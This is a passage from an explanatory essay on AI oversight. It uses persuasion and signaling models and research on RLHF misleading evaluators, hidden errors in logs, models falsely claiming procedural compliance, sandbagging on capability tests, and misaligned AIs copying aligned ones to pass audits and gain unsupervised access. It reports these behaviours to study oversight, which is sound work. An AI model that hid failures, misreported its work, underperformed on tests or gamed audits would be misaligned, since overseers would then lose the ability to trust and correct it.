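These experiments force the adviser to be wrong half the time, whereas a real AI normally argues for an answer it has worked out itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead have a stronger model solve a programming or logic problem and defend its own solution, while a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They find that this defence makes judges more willing to agree, whether the solution is right or wrong.

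They then added a critic, a model that could agree or disagree with the solution. For three of the five pairs of models, this cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often it rejected correct ones. The other two pairs showed no benefit. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, and all the judges were AI systems.

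*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead tries to make persuasion irrelevant. The user accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim passes. If each limit is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim passes five checks at most 1 time in 32. If true claims always pass, acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of at least 32, however well the AI argues. The hard part is finding checks whose limits hold against an AI that knows about them.

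### What the experiments show about an AI's values

These experiments measured how people respond to arguments about policies, donations and factual questions. The researchers didn't ask anyone whether the persuader's values matched their own, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't even tell people whether they were talking to an AI.

The consultancy experiments offer a rough analogy. A consultant arguing for the true statement helps the judge, as an aligned AI would, and one arguing for the false statement works against her. The judges in the latest study accepted both equally often, so their acceptance carried no information about which one they faced. But the researchers told each consultant which side to argue, for one question at a time. A real overseer might see an AI's conduct over many months, which could expose a difference in values that doesn't show in one conversation. However,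 there is no answer key for an AI's values, as there is for a quiz. Researchers could measure a false approval rate for values only by testing overseers on AI systems whose values they already knew, perhaps including some they had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

### When deferring is the right choice

An overseer can approve almost everything an AI proposes without being fooled. If 90% of its proposals are good, approving all of them makes her right 90% of the time. From the outside, though, justified deference and successful manipulation can look the same.

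*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives conditions under which a human is justified in deferring to an AI. It begins with an AI that shares her values and faces the same decisions. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she should be willing to hand over any decision to such an AI when she has *total trust* in it. This means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she expects at least that amount too. For example, if she learns that the AI gives a plan at least a 0.6 chance of being good, her own probability must be at least 0.6.

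If the human and the AI may have different values, the condition is stricter. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning the AI's beliefs and aims, the AI must prefer it too. An AI fails this test even if it is only slightly more willing than she is to approve plans. But if she hands over only some decisions, the disagreement may never matter.

The running example shows how accuracy can make up for different values. Suppose the overseer lets the AI decide. The AI uses its private test to estimate how likely a plan is to be good, and approves the plan if its estimate is at least 20%. The overseer's own threshold is 50%.

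| Accuracy of the AI's test | Chance that a plan is good if it passes | If it fails | What the AI approves | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 22% | everything | 30% |
| 70% | 50% | 16% | plans that pass | 70% |
| 80% | 63% | 10% | plans that pass | 80% |
| 90% | 79% | 5% | plans that pass | 90% |

Without the AI, she is right 70% of the time, so she should defer if the test is more than 70% accurate. This holds even though the AI would accept plans that she considers far too risky, because the test rarely leaves a plan in the range where they disagree. If the AI had to judge a plan without testing it, the plan would have a 30% chance of being good, and the AI would approve it against her wishes. So it makes sense for her to defer on plans that the AI can test well and judge the others herself.

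A greater range of options can also compensate for different values. In an example from the same paper, a person and an agent with identical beliefs and values decide whether to open boxes with uncertain payoffs. The person can open three boxes and gains 0.67 per box on average. The agent can open the same three and two better ones, and averages 1.9. Even if it kept 1 per box for itself, she would still do better by delegating. But according to the paper, access to more options can also make things much worse if some of them are bad for her.

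To use these models, the overseer needs to know the AI's accuracy and roughly what it wants. If she learns both only from the AI's own account, she still has to judge its messages. A record of the AI's past decisions, scored by someone else, would be better evidence.

### When good advice displaces the overseer's own checking

Even an honest adviser can make decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, September 2026) models a person who receives advice, chooses how much to investigate for herself, and then acts. She understands the advice perfectly and updates correctly, but investigating takes effort. The paper measures the quality of her final decision without subtracting that effort, because it often falls on her alone and is hard for others to observe.

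If there are only two possible states, such as a good plan and a bad one, advice never lowers the average quality of her decisions. This holds for any set of options and payoffs, and for a broad class of investigation costs. The running example therefore can't show the problem. With three states it can arise, as in the paper's example of a clinician deciding whether to treat a patient:

| Patient's condition | Probability | Payoff from treatment |
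|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.3 | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 |

Leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0.

- *Without advice*, the clinician investigates before deciding, mainly because missing a severe case is serious and treating the wrong patient is harmful. Her decisions are worth 0.364 on average.
- *With an AI that identifies every severe case*, she treats those patients at once. Among the rest, two thirds would be harmed by treatment, and investigating further is no longer worth the effort to her. She treats none of them, including the low-risk patients who would have benefited. Her decisions are worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

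The AI's advice is always accurate, but it lowers her decision quality by about 17.6%. She still prefers to have it because she values the saved effort more than the lost quality. Chen and colleagues also show that, whenever harmful advice of this kind is possible, making advice steadily more informative can first worsen decisions and then improve them. Making advice easier to understand can also lower decision quality.

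The models judging code and logic problems showed something similar. In one of the two pairs where a critic did not improve the judge's accuracy, the judge independently checked 67% to 82% of the solutions it judged correctly when it had only the first model's answer or defence. Once the critic had also commented, the judge checked only 16% to 31% of them, relying on the critic's opinion instead of its own work.

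So accurate advice from an AI can still reduce how much an overseer finds out for herself. An AI with its own aims could exploit this by being accurate about the urgent cases and relying on the overseer to stop checking the rest. The overseer could guard against this by investigating a random sample of the cases where the AI's advice makes further checking seem unnecessary.

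## When the AI has been trained to win approval

An AI can end up with misleading messages that suit its overseer without choosing them, because developers often train language models on people's approval. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People rate or compare the model's outputs.
2. Developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings.
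3. They adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and how the reward model scores it. These can diverge during training, which directly raises only the score. People's approval tends to rise with the score because the reward model copies their judgments. Correctness rises only to the extent that those judgments are accurate.

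### Who moves first

In the persuasion model, the overseer knows the AI's policy before she responds to it. RLHF reverses this order, because training fits the AI's policy to the evaluators' existing habits.

Suppose 30% of plans are good, and evaluators approve any plan whose summary mentions no failed test. Before training, the AI writes these clean summaries for 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. The evaluators' rule is sensible, because 63% of the plans they approve are good. Training then rewards clean summaries whether or not the plan is good. If the AI then writes them for every good plan and 90% of bad ones, the evaluators approve 93% of plans, and only 32% of those are good.

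An overseer who knew the AI's new policy would reject everything. The cap of 60 approvals in 100 fails here because the evaluators still judge clean summaries by what they used to indicate. Developers can collect new ratings, which gives the evaluators another chance to respond, but each round of training fits the AI to the evaluators' habits in that round.

None of this requires an intent to deceive, because step 3 strengthens whatever wording scored well, much as a spam filter selects for spam that can get past it.

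Small biases in the ratings can become large ones in the AI's behaviour. Suppose evaluators prefer the more reassuring of two summaries 55% of the time. A standard reward model then gives that summary a reward about 0.2 higher, the natural logarithm of 55/45. Developers usually penalise the AI for moving far from its starting point. With a penalty weight of λ, training multiplies the odds of reassuring wording by e^(0.2/λ). If λ is 0.1, an AI that initially used reassuring wording half the time ends up using it 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives formal conditions that connect preference data to a bias in the reward, and that bias to a drift towards uncritical agreement.

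Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer rating questions without holding a real opinion. In two RLHF datasets, they found that evaluators' inconsistencies lean in particular directions and so don't average out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent evaluators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful. An AI trained on such ratings learns partly from how the questions were asked.

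### When evaluators see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models evaluators who see a partial record of the AI's work, such as a log file. An evaluator uses the record to form a belief about what happened and estimate how valuable it was. When she compares two records, she tends to prefer the one with the higher estimate, more reliably when the difference is large. The training process wrongly assumes that she saw everything.

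With unlimited comparisons, and records that depend on events in a fixed way, RLHF favours the policy with the highest *apparent value*, the average of her estimates. A policy's *true value* is the average of what its outcomes are really worth to her. She overestimates some outcomes and underestimates others, and Lang and colleagues use these two errors to define two failures. Both involve comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the highest true value.

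- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy increases the average overestimate and has a higher apparent value.
- *Overjustification* means that a policy reduces the average underestimate but has a lower true value. The AI gives up something she cares about in order to look as good as it is.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting accounting for last week's work, leaving no time to plan next steps.

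They prove that if the policy RLHF favours isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy isn't one that RLHF favours, the favoured policy must show at least one of these failures. The reasoning is short:

1. For any policy, apparent value equals true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate.
2. The favoured policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best one, and a lower true value. The overestimate minus the underestimate must therefore be larger for the favoured policy.
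3. So it has a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both. A larger overestimate is deceptive inflation, because apparent value went up. A smaller underestimate is overjustification, because true value went down.

In one example, an AI installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The AI first installs some drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install a second package, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also run the second installation with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so hiding a failure subtracts a further 1.

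If a log shows only the drivers, either the AI stopped, for a total of 1, or it hid a failure, for a total of −5. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, she values the log at −2, while she values a log with a visible failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her estimate by 2 but lowers the true total by 1. The table gives the averages for this case and for one where the installation rarely works and the evaluator is much more suspicious.

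| What the AI does after the drivers | True value (works 50% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 0.5) | True value (works 10% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries the package and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the package and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the evaluator wants the AI to try the package and log any errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them. She overestimates each hidden failure by 3, or 1.5 on average, so this is deceptive inflation. RLHF trains the AI to log honestly only if her suspicion is above 5/6.

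In the second case, the AI should stop after installing the drivers. But the evaluator would read the short log as a probable cover-up, so RLHF trains the AI to overjustify by attempting an installation that fails nine times in ten and leaving the errors visible. When the chance of success is above zero but below 1/3, RLHF never trains the AI to stop, however suspicious the evaluator is. To the evaluator, a hidden failure looks the same as stopping and a success looks better, so trying and hiding any failure always has a higher apparent value than stopping.

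The first case also shows why the order of moves matters. Once the AI has learned to hide errors, a log that mentions only the drivers always means a hidden failure, so the correct suspicion is 1, not 0.5. An evaluator who knew this would value such logs at −5, and the AI would no longer benefit from hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove in general that apparent and true value are equal if the human knows the AI's exact policy and reasons perfectly. They call this case unrealistic, but the same assumptions protect the receiver in the persuasion model.

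The result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. In the paper's model, the record depends only on events, so the AI can't add its own account of what it did. This omission matters to an overseer who reads summaries.

### Measured changes in false approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and nobody instructed them to mislead anyone.

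For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 engineering and computer-science students for the programming task. The readers had three minutes per question, while the programmers had ten and could run the code. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and evaluated the models before and after RLHF. Evaluators didn't know which version they were judging, and earned more for correct judgments.

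| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reuses these results, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

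These figures limit how much evidence an approval can provide, because its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the false approval rate. With the task-specific ratings, training lowers that limit from 2.4 to 1.5. For a plan with a prior of 0.3, an approval could have raised the probability to at most 0.51 before training, just enough for a threshold of 0.5, and to at most 0.40 afterwards. These estimates are rough, since the false approval rates come from questions that the models found hard. But on the reading task with task-specific ratings, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

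The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and made consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators became more confident in their mistakes, but the payment scheme discouraged them from reporting that they were unsure, so their stated confidence isn't a true probability.

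The study is two years old, and its models are tiny by the standards of 2026. Later work has mostly measured something other than false approval:

- *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. More than 80% of responses then got the top rating, an increase of 48%. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2% and paltering, which means misleading with true statements, by 4.1%. All four also rose substantially on a benchmark about marketplaces. This shows a change in style that people liked, without showing how many false claims they came to accept.
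- *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) points the other way. It looks at models that respond to a harmful request with a fake answer, one that seems to comply but is wrong. Among six public checkpoints (saved versions of models), those trained to imitate examples faked slightly more often than those trained further with DPO, and the difference was well within chance (p = 0.44).

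The second result is weak evidence against Wen and colleagues' finding. Six checkpoints could reveal only a large difference, and a model can fake fewer harmful answers while becoming more persuasive about its ordinary mistakes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training on preferences makes every kind of dishonesty worse. The 2024 study is still the best direct measurement of false approval before and after RLHF, but nobody has established how far it applies to much larger models.

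### When the AI promises to follow a procedure

*The Compliance Gap*, the May 2026 paper that treats a trained model's text as a persuasion signal, examines whether AI systems do what they say they are doing. For example, an AI might agree to a user's request to open 50 files one at a time, then process them all with a single command. The paper defines the gap as the share of sessions in which the AI claims to follow the procedure minus the share in which a log of its actions shows that it did.

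Its thirteen experiments cover 2,031 sessions, mostly with six models from 2024 and 2025. In the default condition, no model read the files individually in any of 60 sessions, although the text claimed compliance in at least 90% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed all ten times and took the shortcut each time. When the experimenter removed the tools that made shortcuts possible, the average share of files read individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. A single correction during the session fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where it was tried.

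These numbers suggest that these models' assurances about procedure were a poor guide to what they did. The size of the headline figure is less certain, because the paper describes the default wording as "check these files" and it is unclear how explicitly those prompts also asked for individual reading. When the prompt said not to read in batches, compliance was at least 90% for four of the six models, 10% for Llama 3.3 and 0% for GPT-4o.

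The paper never compares a model before and after RLHF, so its data don't show that RLHF caused the gap. But compliance varied by task in a way that fits that explanation. Models recorded reasons for their decisions 97% of the time, which produces text that evaluators might like. They masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time, and masking doesn't produce such text.

According to the paper's first theorem, the gap is inevitable when the reward depends only on text. The proof shows that some policies with the highest reward serve the user better than others, since the reward ignores how the AI works. The proof also relies on the assumption that training settles on the shortcuts. This is plausible, but the AI could also follow the instruction, since it would earn the same reward.

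According to the second theorem, nobody can detect the gap from text alone. The sound part of the argument is the *data processing inequality*, a result from information theory that implies a reader can't get more information about the AI's behaviour from a text than the text contains. But the inequality doesn't determine how much information the text contains. The proof covers only the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict, and assumes that this part is statistically independent of the text. If the AI either complies or doesn't, this assumption holds only when the text reveals nothing about compliance or reveals it completely.

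Suppose that in half of its sessions an AI promised to follow the procedure, and that it complied in 95% of those sessions and 5% of the others. A promise would then have a likelihood ratio of 19, which would violate the theorem's assumption. An overseer therefore can't use the theorem to decide how much to trust a promise.

In the paper's test, nine non-experts read the text of 29 sessions and labelled each as genuine, partial or false compliance. They agreed only slightly more often than chance, and the majority recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random labelling would have got about five of those right, so the readers seem to have leaned towards disbelief. Language models given the same task were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, against 33% for guessing. The text may contain a little information about whether compliance is genuine, but 29 sessions are too few to be sure.

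Bayesian persuasion fits these results poorly. A committed sender holds back its favourable message often enough to keep it believable, but the assurances in the default condition appeared almost every time and were almost never true. RLHF may well have shaped them to please evaluators who couldn't see the log. Lang and colleagues model this situation, in which the evaluator doesn't know the policy.

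### Showing evaluators more

The most direct response is to let evaluators see what the AI did. *The Compliance Gap* recommends keeping logs of the AI's actions by default and reports that automatic scoring of these logs is at least 95% accurate. The software that runs the AI's tools writes the logs, not the AI.

Evaluators may not need to see the full record of every attempt. In the first installation case, suppose they see it for a random share k of the AI's attempts during training, and the reward is their average estimate. Hiding errors then has an apparent value of 4.5 − 1.5k, against 3.5 for logging them, so hiding earns less reward once k is above 2/3. If the developers also subtract 17 points for every hidden failure they find, k only has to be above 1/10. Random checks work as long as the AI can't tell which attempts will be checked.

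Seeing more of an AI's work helps evaluators only if they can interpret it. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could read and run the whole program, but they still approved more wrong programs after the model was trained with RLHF. Giving evaluators more time isn't a complete solution either. The people who gave the task-specific ratings had no time limit, and training on those ratings produced the largest rise in mistaken judgments.

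Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading models with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. It did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises unintentionally.

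### Modelling what evaluators can see

Developers could instead leave what evaluators can see unchanged and correct for its limits. If they knew what an evaluator believes after seeing each record, they could infer her values from her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four cases where standard RLHF learned the wrong policy, and the corrected method found the right one in three.

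It failed in the first installation case. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value she puts on the two outcomes. Her choices fit equally well with a reward that strongly favours success with error messages suppressed and penalises success without suppression. An AI trained on that reward would still hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty about the reward the *ambiguity*, and more feedback on the same records cannot remove it. They credit one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained there too.

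In the other example, an AI installs a package. A successful installation leaves no message in the log unless the AI asks for a long report, which the evaluator doesn't want. If she is 90% sure that silence means success, standard RLHF teaches the AI to skip the installation. If she gives it only a 10% chance, standard RLHF teaches the AI to produce the long report. Here the corrected method has no ambiguity to contend with, and it learns to install the package without the report in both cases.

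The correction requires developers to know what evaluators believe, which varies from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but only for cases without ambiguity. They add that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system, so a practical version would have to model people's expectations about the few features they care about.

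They also suggest letting evaluators question the AI about the parts of its work they can't see. The evaluators would then need a way to ensure that the AI reports what it has observed, not what they would like to hear. Lang and colleagues described this as an unsolved problem in 2024.

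## When the AI's own values are what the overseer wants to learn

An overseer who approves many plans from the same AI may care more about the AI's values than about any one plan. To find out what her approvals reveal about those values, we make the AI's *type* the state she doesn't know. The aligned type wants her to approve good plans and reject bad ones. The misaligned type gains from every approval, like the AI in the running example.

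### Approval from two types of AI

Suppose the overseer's AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and 30% of either type's plans are good. The aligned AI recommends only good plans, so she approves 30 of its plans in 100. The misaligned AI recommends every good plan and as many bad ones as she will tolerate. Out of 200 plans, 100 from each type, 60 are good, so she will accept up to 60 bad recommendations. All of these come from the misaligned AI, so it can recommend 60 of its 70 bad plans, or 6 in 7, if something holds it to that rate.

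She then approves 90% of the misaligned AI's plans and 30% of the aligned AI's, so the likelihood ratio of approval for an aligned versus a misaligned AI is 30/90 = 1/3. An approval lowers the probability that the AI is aligned from 0.50 to 0.25, and a rejection raises it to 0.875. The same approval raises the probability that the plan is good from 0.3 to 0.5, so approval is again evidence that the plan is good and that the AI is misaligned.

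If nothing holds the misaligned AI to its rate, it recommends all 100 plans. Only 60 of the 130 recommendations the overseer receives are good, so she rejects everything. If at least 4 in 7 AIs are aligned, she approves the recommended plans anyway, and the ratio is 0.3.

Over several plans, the overseer can quickly learn whether the AI is aligned. If it recommends nine of its first ten, the odds that it is aligned fall from 1:1 to about 1:2,800. The overseer should then reject its next recommendation, because only a third of the misaligned AI's recommendations are good. A misaligned AI that wants approvals over many months therefore has a reason to recommend fewer plans, and it could hide its misalignment completely by recommending only good ones.

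### When better plans reverse the sign

An aligned AI might also propose better plans, since it is trying to find good ones. Suppose a share g of its plans are good, while the misaligned AI's share is still 30%. If the misaligned AI still recommended 6 in 7 of its bad plans, approval would be evidence of alignment once g exceeded 90%.

But as g rises, the average recommendation becomes more credible, so the misaligned AI can recommend more bad plans. Once g reaches 40%, it can recommend every plan and the overseer will still approve. An aligned AI can't have an approval rate above 100%, so approval never becomes evidence of alignment while she has only the AI's recommendations to judge by.

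The sign can flip if the overseer has her own check. Suppose the check catches some bad plans and never flags a good one, and the misaligned AI recommends every plan.

| Bad plans the check catches | Misaligned AI's plans she approves | Approval favours alignment if the aligned AI's share of good plans is | Likelihood ratio if that share is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | (never) | 0.60 |
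| 50% | 65% | above 65% | 0.92 |
| 80% | 44% | above 44% | 1.36 |
| 95% | 33.5% | above 33.5% | 1.79 |

Even a perfect check would only raise the last figure to 2, because she would still approve the misaligned AI's good plans. Her evidence about values would then come entirely from the difference in plan quality. If a capable misaligned AI matched the aligned one's plans for as long as it needed her trust, the ratio would be 1. The hostile AI in Fudenberg and Liang's model also passes every available check.

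### Pooling and separating

In game theory, two types *pool* when they behave alike, so behaviour reveals nothing about type, and *separate* when an observer can tell them apart for certain by their behaviour. The AIs that win 30% and 90% approval are in between, a case that *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) calls partially separating. The paper models deception in computer networks, where the receiver has a detector that sometimes raises an alarm when the sender misrepresents its type.

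When aligned and misaligned AIs pool, meaning they send the same message, the overseer can ignore the message and rely on the detector alone. Suppose half of the AIs are aligned and all of them claim to be. If the detector raises an alarm for 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and raises the probability of alignment from 0.50 to 0.82. An alarm lowers it to 0.11. Pawlick and colleagues find that detectors built to catch more lies encourage more honest signaling than detectors built to avoid false alarms. In some of their numerical results, a more accurate detector even benefits the deceptive sender.

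They also prove that their game has no separating equilibrium, but this doesn't carry over to AI. In their game, both types want the receiver to misjudge them, as might happen when a network operator disguises real machines as decoys and decoys as real machines. An aligned AI wants the overseer to recognise it, and the overseer can do so if there is something an aligned AI is willing to do that a misaligned AI isn't.

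### Acts that cost a misaligned AI more

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence showed how education could reveal a worker's ability even if it taught nothing. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they believe are productive and 1 to others, and a year of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker 1. If employers pay 2 only to people with at least a year and a half of education, productive workers study because they gain 1 in pay at a cost of 0.75. Unproductive workers don't, because the same education would cost them 1.5. Any requirement between one and two years separates the types equally well, but a longer one wastes more of the productive workers' time.

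For an AI, the reward might be permission to run unsupervised. Suppose this is worth 10 to both an aligned and a misaligned AI, and that to get it the AI must first accept a trial period in which the overseer reviews every action. Each week of the trial lowers an aligned AI's payoff by 1, because it delays useful work, and a misaligned AI's payoff by 2, because it also delays whatever that AI would do unsupervised. If the overseer requires a trial of between 5 and 10 weeks, only the aligned AI accepts.

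The result changes if a misaligned AI has more to gain. If running unsupervised is worth 30 to it, the overseer needs a trial of more than 15 weeks to deter it, but the aligned AI gives up at 10 weeks, so no trial length separates the two. An act that imposes a loss on the AI can separate the types only if the reward, divided by that loss, is smaller for the misaligned type. This condition is hard to meet because an AI with harmful aims may gain the most from unsupervised access.

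Few of an AI's actions clearly meet the condition, and written assurances don't. Volunteering a flaw that the overseer would have missed looks more promising. An approval-seeking AI loses an approval by doing this, while an aligned AI loses nothing because it wants her to reject a bad plan. But if one admission makes her trust the AI enough to approve five more of its bad plans, the approval-seeking AI will make the admission too. Admissions are therefore better evidence when the plan matters more to the AI than the trust it would gain.

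An AI gives up more by accepting limits, such as detailed logs or permissions that the overseer can withdraw, if it wants to do things that the limits prevent. But a misaligned AI that expects the limits to end soon gives up little by accepting them.

Spence's argument also depends on the AI choosing the act because of what it gains and loses. If a developer trains every model to volunteer its flaws, both types may do so out of habit. The admissions would still help the overseer judge plans, but they would no longer separate the types.

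### When ability goes with good values

A type can also stand out by doing something the other type can't. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study an overseer who knows neither an AI's abilities nor its bias, which is the difference between the action it prefers and the one she prefers. She first tests the AI and then decides which actions to permit. A capable AI can underperform on the test to look weak, but a weak AI can't fake abilities it lacks.

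Suppose the more capable models are also less biased. The overseer then wants to give them more freedom, they want it too, and the weaker models can't pass the test required to get it. The ability test in effect also screens out misalignment, and Bergemann and colleagues show that the overseer does as well as if she knew every model's ability and bias.

If the more capable models are more biased, the overseer would like to restrict them more tightly. But a capable model could then underperform on tests to get the freedom meant for weaker ones. So the best she can do is offer every model the same set of permitted actions, and testing doesn't help her.

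The paper is a preliminary draft with deliberately simple examples, and these two results assume that the overseer knows how ability and bias vary together. In practice, she would need to find out which of the two cases applies, and she couldn't do that from the AI's own test results.

### When the choice of audit is a signal

An AI might also influence which audit it undergoes, for example by proposing one or by deciding which records to open. In the persuasion models, the sender picks its disclosure policy before it knows the state. But if the state is the AI's type, the AI already has its values when it chooses, so the overseer can learn from the choice as well as from the audit's result.

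*Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (Perez-Richet, 2014) analyses a sender who knows its type before choosing a test. Suppose 30% of AIs are aligned, the overseer approves an AI if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be aligned, and one available audit perfectly reveals whether an AI is aligned.

1. An aligned AI could always choose the perfect audit and win approval. In any equilibrium, it must therefore win approval every time.
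2. A misaligned AI copies the aligned AI's choice, because a different choice would give it away.
3. The choice itself therefore leaves the overseer's belief at 0.3, and only the audit's result can move it. For her to approve, a misaligned AI can pass at most 3 times in 7.

An aligned AI is therefore at least 7/3 times as likely to be approved as a misaligned one, whichever audit the AIs choose. Perez-Richet shows that every outcome between a 3/7 pass rate for misaligned AIs and a perfect audit can be an equilibrium. Only the 3/7 outcome can't be improved for one type without hurting the other, and it is also the best outcome for a committed sender. If the AI breaks ties in favor of the overseer thinking more highly of it, the aligned type chooses the perfect audit.

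Skreta and Koessler (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, extend the analysis to many states and several receivers. They look for stable policies, meaning that no group of sender types could credibly propose an alternative they all prefer. Full disclosure is stable in many common settings, including the yes/no one here, and remains an equilibrium even if the sender can choose any disclosure policy.

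These results depend on a perfect audit, which researchers don't have for an AI's values. If no audit can prove that an AI is aligned, Perez-Richet's model allows almost any outcome, including one where every AI undergoes an uninformative audit. An aligned AI would gain nothing by proposing a stricter audit if the overseer took any unusual proposal as a sign of misalignment. She can avoid this problem by choosing the audit herself.

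Small changes in the available audits can also have large effects. Suppose now that 70% of AIs are aligned, so the overseer would approve without an audit. Suppose also that an audit gives a noisy score that is higher on average for aligned AIs. The table shows what happens if both types of AI choose an audit of a given strength.

| Gap between the types' average scores (standard deviations) | Aligned AIs she approves | Misaligned AIs she approves |
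|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 95.7% | 87% |
| 1.3 | 90.3% | 50% |
| 2.8 | 95.6% | 14% |
| 3.0 | 96.3% | 11% |

An aligned AI does well with a weak audit, which hardly changes the overseer's favourable view, and with a strong one, which clearly identifies it as aligned. If the available audits have gaps from 0.6 to 2.8, it slightly prefers the weakest, and the misaligned AI copies it. If an audit with a gap of 3.0 becomes available, both switch to it, and the misaligned AI's approval rate drops from 87% to 11%. This assumes that the two sides reach the equilibrium the aligned AI prefers, which Perez-Richet defends with three arguments about how a receiver should interpret surprising choices.

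### When a misaligned AI won't copy

The misaligned AI copies in these examples because the overseer would reject it anyway if she knew its type. Copying can become unattractive when her response varies with her belief. Suppose she gives the AI a share of a computing budget equal to her probability that its project serves the hospital. An aligned AI's project does so with probability 0.8 and a misaligned AI's with probability 0.2, and each AI knows its own probability. The AI's payoff is the square root of its share.

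1. If the overseer believed without any audit that the AI was aligned, it would get √0.8, or about 0.894. A misaligned AI would imitate it, since an AI that she knows to be misaligned gets only √0.2, or about 0.447.
2. Suppose instead that the aligned AI accepts an audit that has a 64.4% chance of revealing whether the project serves the hospital, and otherwise reveals nothing. A misaligned AI that imitated it would expect 0.644 × 0.2 + 0.356 × 0.894, which is about 0.447. It no longer gains by copying.
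3. The aligned AI expects about 0.834. It gives up 0.06 to distinguish itself from the misaligned type.

Here the overseer learns the AI's type from its willingness to be audited, before seeing any result. The audit works like education in Spence's model because it is riskier for the misaligned AI, whose project would fail four times in five.

*Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender* (Hedlund, 2017) studies senders who always want the receiver's belief to be higher. In the equilibria that survive a standard restriction on the receiver's beliefs, either the choice of test reveals what the sender knows, as in this example, or the test's result fully reveals the state. In an earlier version, *Bayesian signaling* (Hedlund, 2014), the better type can separate itself only by using tests it would otherwise avoid.

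*Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) finds that the types may pool if good news is sufficiently more costly to produce than bad news. The receiver can then learn less than she would from a sender who knew nothing in advance. So an overseer who wants an aligned AI to stand out should avoid making favourable evidence too costly to produce.

### What a clean test run shows

Developers usually test an AI's behaviour before releasing it. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) ask how much passing such tests should reassure developers. In their example, a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 uses only if it never writes insecure code in testing. An aligned assistant never does so.

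The answer depends almost entirely on how a misaligned assistant would behave.

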